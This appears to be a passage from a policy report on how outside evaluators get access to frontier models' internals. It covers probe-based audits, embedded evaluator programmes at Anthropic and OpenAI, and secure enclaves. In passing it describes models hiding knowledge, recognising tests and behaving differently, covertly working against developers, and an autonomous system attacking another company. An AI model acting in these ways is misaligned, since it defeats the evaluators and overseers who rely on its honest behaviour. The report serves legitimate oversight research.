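The framework rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. It rates reading internals high for theft and accidental exposure, and changing internals high for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and access persistence. It rates even ordinary prompting high for jailbreaks. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, since they rest on expert judgement, research and public incidents that mostly didn't involve evaluators.

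These ratings are too coarse for a platform that gives remote access to internals. The category for reading internals covers both activations and weights, and it is rated high for theft because weights can be copied directly. The category for changing internals includes permanent backdoors, whereas an nnsight intervention lasts for one run and affects only that user's experiment. The risk should be much lower than either rating suggests if the host isolates users' code properly, but the ratings are about right if it doesn't.

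The recommendations are for developers, evaluators and governments to agree on common terms, perhaps AL1 to AL3, and to specify which access each type of test needs. They should also develop shared security practices and use evidence from real evaluations and incidents to revise the framework. The suggested protections include session logs, logins that expire automatically, environments that don't allow exports, and contracts that require evaluators to delete data.

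Most of this would fit a platform that runs researchers' code beside the model. The advice to limit each interface to a defined task, and to give evaluators only what they need for it, is harder to apply. It works for a test somebody has already designed, but it suits exploratory research poorly.

### Testing a closed model for hidden knowledge

Suppose an auditor suspects that a closed model knows more about a dangerous subject than it admits. The model judges whether statements about the subject are true, and it is right only half the time, no better than guessing. The auditor writes 2,000 statements, half of them true, and uses 1,500 to train a linear probe. If $h$ is the activation vector at a statement's last token after a chosen layer, the probe estimates

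$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The auditor then tries the probe on the other 500 statements, which cover different topics within the subject. A useless probe would usually score between 46% and 54%. A score of 90% would suggest that the model distinguishes true statements from false ones internally but doesn't show it in its answers.

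The wording of the statements might have revealed which were true, for instance if the true ones tended to be longer. The auditor can check by training the same kind of probe on a much weaker model that shouldn't know the subject. If that probe also scores 90%, the closed model's score is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. A score near 50% on the closed model wouldn't rule out hidden knowledge, because the knowledge could be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

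The server would only have to return the probe's accuracy. The proposals differ on whether the auditor could run the test:

| Proposal | Would the auditor get to use the probe? | Would an interface like nnsight be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane | Possibly, since remote analysis is a goal but not a requirement | Yes |
| Bucknall and Trager | No, because their research API leaves out internals | It would go beyond what they recommend |
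| Casper and colleagues | Yes | Yes for the probe, but they also want documents and data |
| Kembery and colleagues | It depends on the auditor and the evidence about risk | Yes, if the developer approves |
| AL1 | No | It would go beyond AL1 |
| AL2, as Charnock and colleagues list it | Not necessarily | It would go beyond the list |
| AL2, as Hurel and colleagues describe it | Yes, if their "selected activations" include a suitable layer | Yes, limited to those layers |
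| AL3 | Yes | Yes for the probe, but AL3 also includes the safety filters and internal reports |
| EU Code | Only if "appropriate" access includes activations | Yes for the probe |

Hurel and colleagues took the levels from Charnock and colleagues, but the two groups describe AL2 differently. An auditor with AL2 access could run the probe under one description but might not be able to under the other, so the label alone doesn't establish what an auditor can do.

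An auditor without activations could still use token probabilities and fine-tuning, both of which AL2 includes. Token probabilities might show that the model leans towards the right answer even when it gives the wrong one. With fine-tuning, the auditor could train the model to answer the 1,500 statements correctly and then test it on the other 500. If its accuracy on the new topics rises to 90%, the model probably had the knowledge already, since the training examples didn't contain it.

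For this question, fine-tuning may be more convincing than a probe, because it shows that the model can use its knowledge. A probe has the advantage of testing the model without retraining it. It is also the better starting point for finding out how the model represents the knowledge and what keeps the model from using it. An interface like nnsight could support both tests.

### The case for relying on outputs

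*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. It argues that black-box tests provide concrete evidence about the system itself and work whatever its internal design. Auditors can easily repeat them, the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and the security risks are smaller. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought many useful evaluations could still be done with prompts alone, though some expected this to change as models became more capable.

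While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is also a weak argument against access to activations, because a language model's source code reveals little about what the model has learned.

Microsoft made a more practical objection in February 2025, when the EU's Code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* opposes a requirement to give evaluators "non-restrictive" access and enough time, computing power and engineering support. It recommends that the Code also recognize external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. The paper names no author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) lists it under a registration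 number that Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) gives for Microsoft's German subsidiary.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to a remote-internals platform, which restricts users by design. The cost still matters, because someone has to run the platform, support its users and pay for the GPUs. Bug bounties cost less and work well for faults that show up in a model's answers, but they are much less suited to finding knowledge that a model doesn't reveal when people ask for it.

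The Code sometimes lets developers rely on their own tests. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can skip the external evaluation if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot for tests of internals, because few outsiders have studied the internals of closed models. But outsiders can learn most of the same skills on large open models through a platform such as NDIF.

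## What access to internals do frontier laboratories give today?

Researchers can use these methods on a closed model only if its developer agrees. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting small teams from outside organizations to their offices. Most of these people study a model's text, training records and documents. One team, from Goodfire, is to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. Under these arrangements, researchers elsewhere still cannot send experiments to a closed model, although they can send them to the open models on NDIF.

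### From launch tests to desks inside the company

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was about to launch. The organizations it worked with included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of frontier models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. An evaluator can run such tests by sending prompts to a checkpoint on the developer's servers, without access to the weights or activations.

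Other evaluators received documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For this review, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages omitted from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models early in 2026, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). This is more than Google's customers normally see. But a chain of thought is text that the model produces, and it can leave out things that influenced the answer. METR would need access to activations to check for them directly.

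Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Its example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The attack arose much earlier in development than a launch test would. The paper adds that the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and that a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

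Access to activations would help most in studying models that recognize when they are being tested. A researcher could look for a direction that represents "this is a test", suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Activations would reveal little about a company's procedures.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

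*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-person METR team can observe training and the operation of safeguards from the inside, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team's members as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. It adds that the rest of METR has no part in the team's work.

Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It reasons that evaluators also work with other companies, that a leak of architectural details would be damaging, and that these details seldom matter for assessing risk. When they do matter, Anthropic can share them after explicit internal approval.

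春夏冬's account doesn't mention activations or gradients. If Anthropic's risk teams use interpretability tools, METR's staff can perhaps use them too, but the rule about architecture could restrict this. Activations reveal details such as a model's width, so METR might need special approval for an experiment that any NDIF user can run on Llama.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic chooses what information a narrow study needs and must approve the results before they are published. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information in certain protected categories, but they may say publicly whether they thought the removal was justified. METR's team is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings,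 but it has the final say on whether a passage belongs to a protected category.

Two of METR's publications from that autumn show that greater access does not always come with greater openness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms. It used only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

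The evaluators saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the fixed categories in the October announcement. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

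In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders thus learned about an important disagreement but couldn't check most of the evidence behind it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against building oversight on judgements of this kind. Auditors have no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and researchers can hardly develop one if they can't examine one another's evidence. This is a good argument for publishing more, but not for giving METR less access. Without the private evidence, METR might not have noticed the possible threshold crossing.

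### Four assessors at OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access there too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Depending on the task, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the staff responsible. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

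| Organization | Task | What its people can use | Activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, computing power for its own tests | Not specified |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | Its own interpretability platform, applied to "model internals" | Yes, by any usual meaning of "internals" |
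| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Not among the items listed |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, transcripts, internal tests and safety documents | Not among the items listed |

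Goodfire's agreement to embed interpretability researchers at OpenAI matters most for the study of internals. Outside evaluators hadn't yet tried white-box access on closed models when Charnock and colleagues defined their three access levels earlier in 2026, so the agreement may produce the first substantial evidence of how such work goes. That evidence could also influence what counts as the "state of the art" under the EU Code.

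But Goodfire's work is the least independent check on OpenAI of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Goodfire will publish what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A contractor can still do excellent science, but the public shouldn't treat Goodfire's results as an audit of OpenAI.

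Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff work at OpenAI on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. OpenAI approves each person in advance and covers the computing costs, but Transluce accepts no payment. The staff can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

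Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't demand a change merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

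OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before findings come out. Such delays are normal for security flaws, where early publication could help attackers. They make less sense for a finding that a company's tests are unreliable, because outsiders may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

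Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the same of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In Von Arx's reading, only two of the four organizations can really talk to employees, and none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list.

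OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners and welcomes the pilots, but agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise.

### Government testers and researcher programmes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (each formerly called an AI Safety Institute) also test closed models. OpenAI named both in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, and said it gave assessors early checkpoints and launch candidates. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the two institutes versions of its systems without safeguards, and details of how the safeguards worked. Testers need this access to measure a model's dangerous abilities and find ways round its protections, but it doesn't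 show them what happens between the model's layers. Governments may have other access under unpublished agreements, so the access described here is a minimum.

Laboratories' programmes for wider groups of researchers mostly change which model people can prompt. Comments on the forum post *Model access for third-parties* mention OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which let organizations apply for fewer restrictions on security work. One commenter recalls that around 2023, OpenAI readily shared the base version of GPT-4, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Researchers can use a base model to study what that later training changes, but if they can only prompt it, they still have black-box access.

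Unlike nnsight, none of these programmes lets a member choose a layer, copy its activations from one prompt into another and get back the altered answer. Fine-tuning services let customers change a model, but customers can't see what changes inside it.

### Tests inside protected hardware

In another arrangement, OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, worked with Anthropic and the UK institute to run an evaluation in a secure enclave. This is a protected area of a computer that encrypts data in memory and can prove which program it is running. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the test. Neither can see what the other supplied, and both receive only the results they agreed beforehand to share.

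This protects the evaluator as well as the developer. A government may not want to show a company its questions about biological weapons, and the company can't train its model to pass a test it hasn't seen. NDIF doesn't give evaluators this protection, because whoever runs the server can read their experiments.

The pilot used GPT-2 in place of a secret model and public biology questions in place of a secret test. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and fits on one GPU. DeepSeek V4-Pro has about a thousand times as many parameters and needs eight GPUs, so the hardware would also have to protect data moving between them. The pilot shows that the procedure can work, but it is weak evidence about speed or reliability at the scale of a frontier model.

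An enclave could also run an interpretability experiment if both sides approved the program, but it would protect the weights only if the program couldn't return them. Both sides would therefore have to check each program's code and limit its output, which would slow exploratory work that needs a new program every few minutes.

### Trusting people or trusting an interface

Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to trust selected people with information that an interface to the model can't provide. Apollo, for example, is to test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. Testing the claims about training and internal use depends largely on training records and logs. Intervening on activations could help with the other two, for instance by making a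 model less aware that it is being tested or by checking whether its written reasoning leaves out a hidden aim.

But embedding serves very few researchers. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI. The small European platform at Ansbach served 16 participants from a single machine. A host can add users to an interface without giving each one a desk or a colleague to answer questions. If every job took two seconds, one copy of a model could run about 43,000 jobs a day. A frontier model would probably take longer per job, but an interface would still have far more capacity than embedding.

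Embedding is also slow to start. Nine weeks passed between Altman's promise and the signed agreements, and Transluce's people started about three weeks after that. Once inside, they can quickly follow up on something unexpected by asking for another document or talking to an engineer. With an interface, most of the delay would come before the first user arrives, while the laboratory builds the isolation and output limits. An approved researcher could then try an idea within minutes.

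Neither approach guarantees independence. OpenAI chooses its assessors, approves their staff and controls their access. A laboratory that ran its own interface could likewise reject users and read their code. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it directly pays one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, according to 春夏冬, but neither exists yet. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support such work.

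A shared platform makes it easier for other scientists to repeat a result. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said reproducing a test may require a model's weights. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an experiment that METR runs there. On a shared platform, a second group could run the same code on the same model without receiving the weights, as long as the laboratory kept that version available.

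The two approaches also put different secrets at risk. An embedded evaluator may read source code, training methods and internal plans, and will still know them after the contract ends. A restricted interface can return a patching score without revealing any of that, but it runs outsiders' programs alongside the weights, so a fault in its isolation could expose the model. Embedded evaluators can use company devices and existing tools that the laboratory already has to secure for its own employees.

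### Does the gap between insiders and outsiders harm research?

*Model access for third-parties*, written in mid-2026, argues that outside safety researchers risk falling far behind laboratory staff. The post is mainly about using AI to do research. Employees with a much better model can get much more done, and outsiders with good ideas may be unable to keep up. The author thinks closing the gap could be worth more than increasing outside organizations' staff tenfold.

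The gap has several possible causes. A laboratory may never release its best model, or may release it months after its own staff start using it. Safety restrictions can block legitimate work, and high prices or usage limits can keep outsiders from running the model as much as employees do. Outsiders may also be unable to fine-tune it for their own tasks.

A fixed delay matters more if progress speeds up. Let $U(T)$ be how much the best internal model multiplies a researcher's output at time $T$, and let $\delta$ be the delay before outsiders get the same model. The insiders' advantage is then

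$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}.$$

This ratio stays constant under steady exponential growth but rises if the growth rate rises. In the post's forecast for software research, insiders in June 2028 would work at 2.8 times the normal speed and outsiders three months behind at about twice the normal speed, a ratio of 1.4. By February 2029, the speeds would be 84 and 9 times normal, a ratio of more than 9. The model is speculative, and the author expects it to overstate the gap because outside researchers do less software work. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that a delay of a few months will set outsiders back more than it used to.

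As of late June 2026, according to the post, the public couldn't buy the most powerful internal models at any price. That concern has eased somewhat since Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available in November. The author also expected restrictions to matter little, but one commenter reported that cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, and another said that Fable often blocked ordinary strategy work.

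People who study AI systems need more than a better chatbot. A commenter on the post says they need fine-tuning and interfaces to model internals, and considers this about as important as access for speeding up research. Open models are a partial substitute. DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026). Many findings about such a model probably carry over to closed models of similar ability, but they can't show how a particular closed model represents a dangerous fact, or whether its developer's training has hidden a problem instead of removing it.

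Laboratories have reasons to be cautious. Some safety information could help malicious people, and details of training or computing power are commercially sensitive. Attackers also target outside organizations. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for public models in March and probed its systems in May. In May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If METR had held secret weights, a similar mistake could have been much more serious. That risk is a stronger reason to keep outside research on a laboratory's own machines than to refuse it altogether.

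The same commenter expects the technical problem to become easier. As laboratories grow and their models become more dangerous, they will want to rely less on trusting every employee, so they will need internal tools that remain safe even if an attacker takes over an employee's account. Once a laboratory has built such tools for its own staff, opening them to some outside researchers should be much easier. If there were only one outsider for every five employees with access, the commenter thinks the additional risk could be small. That depends on who the outsiders are, because an evaluator who also works with a competitor poses a risk that most employees don't.
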